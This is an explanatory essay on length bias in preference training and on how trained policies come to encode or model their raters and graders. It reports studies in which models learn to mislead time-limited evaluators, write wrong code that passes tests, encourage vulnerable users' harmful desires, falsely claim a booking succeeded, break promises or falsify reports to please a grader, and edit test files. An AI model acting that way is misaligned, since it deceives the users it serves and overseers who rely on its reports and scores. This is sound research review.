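This can be hard to notice when a model chooses on behalf of an imagined person. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) describes a dataset in which GPT-4 chose between answers for various personas. For the persona of an AI professor, the chosen answers were clearly longer than the rejected ones, and GPT-4's reasoning used words such as "expert" far more often than for other personas. The paper suggests that the model assumed professors want every possible detail. If so, the choices reflect what GPT-4 expects of professors, which may differ from what real professors prefer.

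### Longer answers from the training algorithm

A model can also learn to write longer answers when no human judges them. Developers often train models on mathematics using a program that gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The answers tend to get longer during this training, and many researchers have taken this as a sign of better reasoning.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the growth to the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO generates several answers to a question and calculates how far each answer's reward is above or below the group average. It then divides this advantage by the answer's length to spread it across the tokens.

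Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, which training divides by the number of tokens in the answer. Each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. For correct answers, the same division favours the short ones.

Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with another that gave some questions too much weight. Answers still grew longer as the reward rose, so part of the growth may reflect useful work. But with the original algorithm, they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, and wrong answers were much longer.

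*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) states this explanation's prediction that training only on correct answers should favour shorter answers, while training only on wrong answers should favour longer ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides some support, finding that a method that learned from both correct and wrong answers produced longer answers than a version that learned only from correct ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones when a small model was trained with GRPO. This is weaker evidence, since the wrong answers may be longer only because they come from harder questions.

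Training on human preferences may have the same flaw. Liu and colleagues found the division by length in all five open-source versions of proximal policy optimization that they list. OpenAI used this algorithm to train InstructGPT, but Liu and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's code. If a model trained with such software writes long answers, its raters may be only partly responsible.

Other algorithms have the opposite effect. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same model twice, changing only the loss formula. Its answers became longer with GRPO and shorter with a related algorithm called GSPO. But answers became longer with GSPO too when the training questions also included mathematics problems that needed more complex reasoning.

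### Which data would decide

Several of these explanations can be true at once, so it is useful to ask how much each one contributes. The last two rows concern the reward model and the trained model, whose bias toward length may differ from the raters'.

| Explanation | Prediction | Data that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| The rater values thoroughness | Padding doesn't help an answer, and an answer key changes few choices | Choices between padded and unpadded versions; the rater's own requests for longer or shorter answers |
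| The rater takes length as a sign of accuracy | The rater switches to correct answers when given a key, but may fall for padding without one | The same pairs, judged with and without a key |
| The rater follows instructions | The preference changes with the guidelines | The same pairs under different guidelines, assigned at random |
| The rater is hurried or strained | The preference varies with time and working conditions | Response times, repeated questions and randomly assigned time limits |
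| An LLM judge supplied the labels | People judging the same pairs show a different preference | Records of who or what made each choice; human judgements of a sample |
| The reward model distorts the choices | It favours length more or less than its raters do | Counterfactual pairs, judged by both |
| The training algorithm changes length | Answers change in length even when a program gives the reward | Training runs that differ only in the algorithm |

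## How a trained policy comes to encode its raters' choices

The formula that describes how training amplifies raters' slight preferences can also be used to infer those preferences. An observer can compare a model before and after training and calculate which of two answers the raters were likely to choose, without seeing any of their choices. The calculation is exact only under ideal conditions.

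### The best policy under a penalty

For a single prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises the average score minus the penalty for leaving the reference model:

Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Both sums run over all possible answers y. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from the reference model π_ref. It is zero when the two give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise.

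Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a result already known from earlier work, that the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

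Putting this expression for r into the quantity that training maximises, and cancelling the terms in π_ref, leaves

β log Z(x) − β × (divergence of π from π*)

The policy does not affect the first term. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

### Choices hidden in two sets of probabilities

The equation for r recovers the reward from the policy, except for the term β log Z(x), which is the same for every answer to a prompt. This term is very hard to estimate. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre calculate in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) that a reasonable estimate of Z takes about 10⁴⁰ sampled answers if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1.

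Fortunately, the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, so the term cancels:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(β log(π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)))

Suppose training tripled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. The odds of A against B rose sixfold, so the predicted odds of a rater choosing A over B are 6^β to 1. If β is 0.1, those odds are 1.2 to 1, or a 54.5% chance.

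Direct preference optimization puts the policy's current probabilities into this formula and adjusts the policy until the formula predicts the raters' recorded choices as well as possible. Training the policy is therefore the same calculation as fitting a model of the raters' choices.

A policy trained this way contains information about how its raters choose, which an observer can recover from the policy's behaviour. This information is an implicit rater model. The policy may or may not also represent its raters internally.

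The observer needs to know the reference model and β as well as the policy. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default but 0.5 for summaries of Reddit posts. With a β of 0.5, the same sixfold change in the odds would mean that raters choose A 71% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect on the policy as dividing β by that constant, so a strong preference with a large β can produce the same policy as a weak preference with a small β.

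The observer also can't compare scores across prompts, because only differences between scores for the same prompt affect the choices and the best policy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the choices determine a unique reward only if the reward of one reference answer is known.

### A slight preference and 72 extra tokens

Suppose the reference model's answers to a prompt have normally distributed lengths, with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 60. The reward rises by 0.001 for each token, quality does not depend on length, and β is 0.05. An answer 100 tokens longer scores 0.1 higher, so raters choose it σ(0.1) = 52.5% of the time.

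The best policy multiplies the probability of each length L by exp(0.001L/0.05), or exp(0.02L). Multiplying a normal distribution by an exponential moves its mean and leaves its spread unchanged. The mean moves by the variance times the coefficient in the exponent:

200 + 3,600 × 0.02 = 272 tokens

After training, the average answer is 36% longer, and about 80% of the trained model's answers are longer than a randomly chosen answer from the reference model. Yet raters comparing the two models' answers would choose the trained model's only about 51.8% of the time.

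The penalty explains why the mean stops at 272. Raising the mean by s tokens adds 0.001s to the reward and 0.05 × s²/7,200 to the penalty. The first extra tokens add almost nothing to the penalty, but each further token adds more than the one before. At 72 extra tokens, one more would add as much to the penalty as the 0.001 it adds to the reward.

Two developers with the same raters can end up with very different models, because the result also depends on β and on how much the reference model's answer lengths vary. If β were 0.01, the mean would rise to 560 tokens. If β stayed at 0.05 but the reference model's lengths had a standard deviation of 30, the mean would rise only to 218, because the model would rarely write long answers for training to favour.

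### Recovering the preference

Now suppose an observer has the two models and knows β, but has none of the preference pairs. The observer measures mean lengths of 200 and 272 tokens and a standard deviation of 60, and reverses the calculation:

0.05 × (272 − 200) / 3,600 = 0.001 per token

This is the original coefficient, and it again predicts that raters choose an answer 100 tokens longer 52.5% of the time.

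The preference is much easier to detect in the policy's answers than in the raters' choices. With 100 answers from each model, the difference in mean length has a standard error of about 8.5 tokens, so a shift of 72 tokens is unmistakable. Detecting a preference of 52.5% in the choices takes at least 1,600 comparisons.

But the policy also preserves any error in what the reward model learned. If the reward model estimated the effect of length from 1,600 pairs that differed by 100 tokens, the standard error would be 0.0005, half the true coefficient of 0.001. Estimates from zero to 0.002 would be within two standard errors of the true value, so the trained model's mean length could be anywhere from 200 to 344 tokens. The observer would recover the learned coefficient precisely but could not tell how far it was from the raters' real one.

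Stopping training early causes a different error. If the mean had reached only 236 tokens, the observer would calculate a coefficient of 0.0005 and conclude that raters choose the longer answer 51.2% of the time. The algorithm can also change length by itself, as Liu and colleagues found when they changed only the loss formula.

Counting features in the answers can mislead the observer too. Suppose the reference model adds one bullet point for every 50 tokens on average. When the mean length rises by 72 tokens, the average answer gains about 1.4 bullet points, even if raters don't care about bullet points. To avoid this mistake, the observer has to compare the probabilities of answers that differ only in bullet points. If raters don't care about them, an ideally trained model would give such answers the same relative odds as the reference model does.

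Zhang and colleagues made comparisons of this kind with Zephyr, a model trained by direct preference optimization on choices by GPT-4. They took pairs of answers that differed in one feature and calculated which answer had gained more probability in training. The version with exclamation marks had gained more 72% of the time, the version with a link 58% of the time, and the version with an affirmative tone only 21% of the time.

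Zhang and colleagues consider these results consistent with the training data, but the match is only partial. Links were more common in the answers GPT-4 had chosen than in those it had rejected, and an affirmative tone was less common. Exclamation marks were slightly less common in the chosen answers (22.5%) than in the rejected ones (24.0%). These simple counts don't account for other differences between the answers, so they may not show what GPT-4 preferred.

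### When the recovered preference is not the rater's

Even with perfect training, the observer recovers the preference that training extracted from the data, which the rater may not share. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a case where the extracted preference was the opposite of the rater's. They trained a model to write better answers when it used the word "AI" than when it didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness.

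In 41.2% of the resulting preference pairs, the chosen answer contained "AI" and the rejected one did not, while the reverse was true in 0.1%. People who labelled answers in the same way produced a similar imbalance of 36.1% to 1.3%.

When Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of answers with similar content that differed mainly in whether they contained the word "AI", it preferred the version without the word 79.4% of the time. But a reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of similar pairs, and the reward recovered from a policy trained by direct preference optimization did so in 74.4%. The share of the policy's answers containing the word rose from 19.4% to 100%.

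An observer who had only the policy would conclude that the rater liked the word "AI". The policy encoded the rankings correctly, since answers with the word usually won. The conclusion fails only for answers that have the word or the quality but not both. Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked the two, so their experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

The training method also affects what an observer can learn about raters from a policy. Matrenok and colleagues compared methods that use a reward model's scores directly with methods that first convert the scores into preferences. Direct preference optimization and a related method, SimPO, need the conversion, and they produced policies with a strong length bias. The methods that use the scores directly produced much less length bias. SimPO made answers shorter overall, so a model that writes short answers can still have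 a strong bias towards length.

### How much of the reward came from length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the reward gained in training came from longer answers. They used proximal policy optimization to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. They then sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band, so that a gain within a band could not come from a large change in length.

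| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Mean length, before and after | Reward gain not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 100 and 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | Users' upvotes | 59.6% | 203 and 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 59 and 94 tokens | 27% |

WebGPT's raters had the weakest preference for longer answers, yet training on their choices more than doubled the length of answers, and length explained all but about 2% of the gain. The 2% is a rough figure because few answers from before and after training were similar in length. With a stronger penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the share that length didn't explain was 15%. Stack Exchange answers had little room to grow because they were already near the maximum length.

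The WebGPT reward model relied on length much more than raters' 55.7% preference for longer answers would suggest. Among eight answers to the same prompt, its scores correlated with length at 0.72 on average. It predicted 61.5% of raters' choices on new pairs. When Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, a new reward model trained on the remaining pairs predicted only 52.6%. It had fewer pairs to learn from, but it also seems to have learned little from the raters' choices once length no longer predicted them.

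Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. On WebGPT's questions, the resulting model beat the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on raters' choices. The judges were language models, which may favour length themselves. But length alone can't explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the reference model prevented repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write more.

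Their results also allow a rough test of the formula for the best policy. In the example with normally distributed lengths, tripling the penalty β cuts the increase in length to a third. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty, the increase on WebGPT fell from 130 tokens to 20, further than the 43 the formula predicts. This mismatch is unsurprising if the reward was not linear in length or training had not reached the optimum.

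*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) offers a closer test, though without human raters. It describes training a model on scores that initially favoured short answers, with four strengths of correction for length. At the four strengths, from no correction to full correction, the average length changed by −35.2%, −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6% respectively. The correlation between correction strength and change in length was 0.983, much as the formula would suggest.

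Training on the fully corrected scores still made answers a third longer. The correction came from an earlier set of answers, and the scores still depended somewhat on length. Longer answers scored higher among incorrect answers and lower among correct ones. Someone who saw only the final model might wrongly conclude that its original judge favored long answers.

Training can also double the length of newer models' answers, but the models can improve without this increase. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training increased Qwen3-8B's average answer on a chat benchmark from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A version that adjusted rewards for length raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8, while its answers averaged 1,178 tokens.

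### Evaluators with three minutes

A policy that encodes what its raters reward may also encode what they fail to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to detect.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

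Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved more of their answers. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
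| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they were not putting in less effort. But the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing.

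The programming task is the clearest example of a policy exploiting a habit of its evaluators. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, the model wrote incorrect programs that passed all the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests.

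Later work casts doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the passage. The policy was given only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. So the policy could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded.

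Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, this time giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed near 50%. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounted for most of the improvement.

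Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the missing information was intentional, because real evaluators also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper doesn't mention this intent, and that a developer would normally treat the missing information as a fault. Either way, the policy learned to be correct when its judge could check the answer and persuasive when the judge could not.

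Similar issues affect the programming results, though less severely. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model.

They also did not repeat the human evaluation. Their corrected model still got 28% of the reading questions wrong, and nobody has tested whether people given three minutes would catch those errors more or less often than they caught errors before training.

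## When exploiting a rater requires a model of the rater

Whether a policy needs an explicit rater model depends on how it exploits the rater. An explicit rater model is an internal representation of the rater or grader that the policy uses to choose its answer. Just as a key contains information about the shape of a lock, a policy can contain information about its raters' choices without representing the raters.

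### Four ways to profit from a preference for length

Suppose that half of a policy's requests ask for an explanation and half for a single fact, and that half of its raters are patient and half are hurried. The table shows how many more points a long answer scores than a short one:

| Request | Patient rater | Hurried rater |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Single fact | +0.4 | −0.8 |

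A policy that always writes long answers scores 0.2 points more on average than one that always writes short ones. It can do this without representing anything about raters, or even distinguishing one request from another, because training only has to make long answers more probable.

A policy that explains at length but states facts briefly gains 0.3 points. It can do this without distinguishing between two kinds of rater, because it only has to tell two kinds of request apart. Real preferences also vary with the kind of request. In Search Arena, length counted about half as much when users wanted to look up a fact, so a policy could gain votes just by recognising such questions.

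To gain 0.4 points, the policy has to give long answers to everyone except hurried raters who want a fact. It needs some sign of who will judge the answer, such as a remark about being late for a train. A very simple explicit rater model that distinguishes these two kinds of people is enough.

A policy might also reason about what the grader believes or rewards. This can't increase its gain from the preferences in the table, since 0.4 is already the maximum, but it helps when what raters reward changes. Suppose new guidelines tell raters to penalise long answers, and the policy learns about the guidelines from a document. If it chooses answers by considering what raters reward, it can switch to short ones immediately. A policy with only learned habits will keep writing long answers until further training changes those habits.

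Even behaviour that looks like deception doesn't require reasoning about beliefs. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who studies how human feedback can fail, told Filan that when he was asked to clean the house as a child, he swept the dirt under the furniture. Emmons and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They define a policy as deceptive if, compared with the policy that would truly be best for the person, it makes the person overestimate the result by more and its result looks better to them.

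By design, the definition doesn't depend on what the policy represents. A cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever a room looks tidy could learn by trial and error to sweep dirt under the couch, without representing anyone's beliefs.

### What a general agent has to know

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) is the best-known version of the argument that controlling something well requires a model of it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that the theorem proves only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Such a policy could take the same action in every situation, so a fixed habit of writing 300 words would count as a model of the rater by that standard.

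Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result. They consider an environment with finitely many states, where an agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

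|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The estimate gets better as the agent fails less often or handles longer sequences.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, a rater might approve of long answers 75% of the time, and an agent might be about to write 100 of them. The agent can press a left button and then try to get at most k approvals, or press a right button and try to get more than k. A competent agent presses the right button if k is 60 and the left one if k is 90. A perfect agent switches at 75, so an observer can infer the approval rate from its choices.

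An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. These goals have 201 subgoals, counting each answer, each response to it and the button. If the agent's chance of success is never more than 10% below the best possible, the formula limits the error to 4.6 percentage points.

The method can also work when the agent doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues tested it in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents that failed completely at some goals. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for such agents, but the average error was low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

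Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, as language models usually do. It requires δ to be below one half. For goals with 2n + 1 subgoals, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L / n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

For the rater who approves 75% of the time, the limit rises from 4.6 to 7.1 percentage points. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by acting randomly, though its choices reveal the environment less precisely. Cifuentes also extends the result to environments that the agent only partly observes. This makes the result more relevant to raters, whose knowledge and patience are mostly hidden from a policy.

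### Why a fixed scorer demands less

Neither theorem is about raters, and ordinary preference training doesn't meet their conditions. A policy trained against one reward model has only the goal of getting a high score. Nobody asks it to win exactly 60 approvals, or to please one rater and annoy another. The proof extracts the agent's knowledge by changing its goal, so it doesn't apply here.

The policy also doesn't have to plan around a rater's reactions, because training usually ends the episode once the reward model has scored the answer. Richens and colleagues prove separately that you can't infer the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent whose goals all concern the next state. This holds even if the agent acts perfectly, because the same policy can be optimal whatever those probabilities are.

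Writing an answer takes hundreds of steps, one for each token, but each step only adds a token to the text. A model of this environment would therefore need to predict only that the text gets longer. It would not include the rater, whose score comes at the end.

A policy can therefore do well against a fixed scorer without a model of the rater, but it may still have one, since language models learn a lot about people from text before preference training begins. A chatbot that had to steer users towards many different goals over long conversations would also come closer to meeting the theorems' conditions.

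Even an agent that meets the conditions might not have an explicit model. The theorems show that someone could work out the probabilities from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues note that this doesn't establish how the agent uses those probabilities, for example whether it plans with them. Recovering a reward from a trained policy's probabilities has the same limit.

### Modelling what raters believe they saw

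Developers may need a model of the rater even if the policy doesn't. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and rated it well. A developer who knew what they believed could attribute the good rating to grasping, which the evaluators valued, rather than to hovering in front of the camera.

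Lang and Forré describe each behaviour by its features. An evaluator gives each feature a value R. The true worth of a behaviour is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. The evaluator's rating instead weights the values by how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present.

Suppose a rater gives 2 points for accuracy and 1 for thoroughness. A long, confident answer is thorough but wrong, so it deserves 1 point. The rater believes it is also accurate and gives it 3. The rater then checks a short answer, finds it accurate but not thorough, and gives it 2.

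A developer who assumes that the rater judged both answers correctly will conclude that thoroughness alone is worth 3 points. One who knows what the rater believed can write down two equations:

- long answer: accuracy + thoroughness = 3
- short answer: accuracy = 2

Thoroughness is therefore worth 1 point, and the developer can lower the long answer's score to what it deserves.

This works only if the rater's beliefs vary enough. If the rater thinks every thorough answer is accurate and every brief one is neither, we can infer from the ratings the total value the rater places on accuracy and thoroughness, but not the value of each. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if evaluators' beliefs about different observations can be combined to represent every possible behaviour. In this example, the rater would have to believe that at least one answer is accurate but not thorough,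 or thorough but not accurate.

Nobody can write down a complete list of what evaluators notice and believe. Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's internal representations instead. A developer could prompt the model to consider an answer as a typical evaluator would, or use an earlier version of the model that might have some of the same blind spots as people. The paper doesn't test either proposal.

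An explicit rater model of this kind would belong to the system that interprets feedback, not to the policy. But it would contain information about which mistakes evaluators miss, and a policy could use the same information to exploit those evaluators.

### Users who are easier to influence

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a policy would learn to treat vulnerable users differently. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as a temptation to use drugs. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and the others preferred responsible advice.

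Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them and kept giving the others appropriate advice. Suppose encouragement gains one point from a vulnerable user and loses one from anyone else. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 0.96 points, while encouraging only the vulnerable users would raise it by 0.02. A policy that couldn't distinguish between the two groups would therefore get the highest average rating by encouraging nobody.

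Williams and colleagues supplied most of what the model needed to make this distinction. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a background for each user. These backgrounds suggested that vulnerable users were gullible or dependent on the therapist and that the others made their own decisions. Williams and colleagues also wrote the instructions for how each group gave feedback. Training then taught the model to connect each background with the reply that earned a better rating. The result also held when the backgrounds didn't describe vulnerable users as gullible, so other differences between the backgrounds were enough for the model to tell the groups apart.

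The model must have used some representation of the kind of user, but it may have been as simple as an association between certain words and an encouraging reply, which would produce the same behaviour. Williams and colleagues didn't examine the model's internal activity, but they did read the reasoning that one trained model wrote in a hidden scratchpad. There, it often justified manipulating users as good for them. However, what a model writes in a scratchpad doesn't always reflect how it reaches its answer.

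In another of their settings, the chatbot didn't need to distinguish between users. It tried to book a ticket, the booking failed, and users tended to give it a bad rating if it admitted this. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, which they had no way to check. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of the booking instead. Both tactics exploit something all the users had in common, so trial and error would have been enough to learn them.

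A policy has fewer opportunities to target paid raters, because its input usually contains nothing about the individual who will judge its answer. It can then exploit only the habits that raters share on average. Williams and colleagues mention one exception, when raters judge their own conversations, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. What those raters wrote could reveal their opinions or how much they knew.

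### Acting on beliefs about the grader

A policy that reasons about its grader should behave differently if it comes to believe that the grader rewards something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained models on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, to change their beliefs about automated graders, which score a model's work during training.

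They mention that Marks and colleagues used this technique in 2025 to teach models what reward models prefer, and that the models then behaved accordingly. That result shows that models can act on a description of a grader's preferences, but not that they would discover those preferences in ordinary training, since the experimenters supplied them.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model would follow the grader's preferences over other people's. They trained two copies of each model. They trained one on documents in which graders reward a compact way of building lists in Python and users prefer ordinary loops, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed. If each copy writes the code it believes the grader prefers, its belief about the grader must be influencing its choice. The documents never described a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no such behaviour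 to imitate.

Each copy had to learn about both the grader and the users. In earlier trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the others shared it. A model acting to please users could then appear to be following the grader.

The researchers applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of these parties against each other, without the grader, the models' choices changed much less over the run. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing whatever they read.

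Another test asked the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds, the scale of the Bradley–Terry model.

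The late version also broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task didn't make it less honest. Most of the change came from reading that the grader rewarded honesty, which made it keep a promise it would otherwise have broken. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

This is much stronger evidence of an explicit model of the rater than a preference for long answers is. A fixed habit would be the same in both copies, and so would a habit that varied only with the request. Højmark and colleagues supplied the beliefs but didn't train the models to act on them, and similar documents had much less effect on the early version.

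The trend was weaker in some of the coding tests, and it comes from a single training run of an older model. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to favour a particular party and tried to identify that party from the models' behaviour. This mostly worked, but a model trained to favour users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

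Højmark and colleagues also cite some evidence from inside newer models, reported by Anthropic in 2026. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found a representation of the grader, and suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The Fable 5 finding comes close to meeting the definition of an explicit model, because it shows both a representation and its effect on the model's choices.

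All of this evidence concerns automated graders. The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment were closer to human raters, but they were also language models. The evidence that policies represent their raters is therefore much better when the rater is a program than when it is a person.

### Systems that hold no model of people

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue that AI safety research should put more effort into building systems that know as little as possible about people. Their examples of human models include a network that accurately predicts whether people will approve of an outcome. A reward model trained on raters' choices is a human model in this sense.

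Their main argument is about checking a system's work. Suppose a system designs public transport for a city, and experts have to judge the design. If the system knows about transport but not about what experts approve of, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it also knows what they approve of, it may have found a design that looks good to them but isn't.

Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of all designs are good, and experts approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, an approved design has a 90% chance of being good. If the system has learned what impresses experts and gets 60% of its bad designs approved, that chance falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. The experts are as skilled as before, but their approval is weaker evidence because the system's design already depends on what they like. Kumar and Garrabrant compare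 this to a student who has studied past exam papers instead of the subject.

They also worry about mistakes in building the system. A system that can accurately predict people's reactions has much of what it needs to manipulate them, so a small error in its goals could be more dangerous than the same error in a system with knowledge only of physics.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that human models are hard to avoid. Developers often can't specify what they want without referring to people's preferences. For example, a transport system has to suit its passengers. Even abstract puzzles reveal a little about the people who designed them. Today's language models are especially far from avoiding human models, since they learn from text that people wrote.

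Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, discussed the proposal with Garrabrant and raised a different objection. Human oversight of how a system reasons might make the system much safer, but avoiding human models would mean giving up that oversight. If people judge the reasoning as well as the result, the system is likely to learn about people in order to satisfy them.

Shah thought that how much a system learns about people would usually depend more on its task than on the source of its feedback. For a system that does physics, feedback on its reasoning might increase the information it gets about people tenfold, a number Shah admitted to making up. For one that does marketing, the increase might be only 1%, because the job already requires knowing so much about people.

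Garrabrant and Shah also differed over whether oversight can work once a system models people, although neither saw this as their central disagreement. Garrabrant thought researchers might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people, but had little hope of telling whether one that thought about people was trying to help or manipulate them. Shah agreed that the second task would be harder but was more optimistic that people could do it, and traced their differences to how optimistic each was about AI safety in general. If Garrabrant is right, human oversight gives a system dangerous knowledge that the overseers can't police, but giving up oversight could be more dangerous if Shah is right.

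### Replacing raters with automatic checks

When a program checks the answers and determines the whole reward, as in some training on mathematics and code, a confident or polite tone doesn't increase the reward unless it affects the result. Such training doesn't directly teach the policy raters' preferences for these cues, and it doesn't reward the policy for identifying which users are easily impressed.

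Automatic checks don't remove what a model has learned about people from other text. They also don't prevent every habit that seems to come from a rater's preference, since the training algorithm alone can make answers longer. And they are of little use for judging advice about a quarrel, where the quality of an answer depends largely on what people think of it.

A policy can also learn to exploit a program that grades its work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks that a program checked, and both learned to edit the files containing the tests. Højmark and colleagues ran their experiment on these models too. Before this training, beliefs about the grader changed one coding choice by an average of 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and 2 in Kimi K2.5. After it, the average effects were 86 and 15 points. Replacing human raters with a program therefore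 doesn't remove the incentive to model whatever gives the reward.

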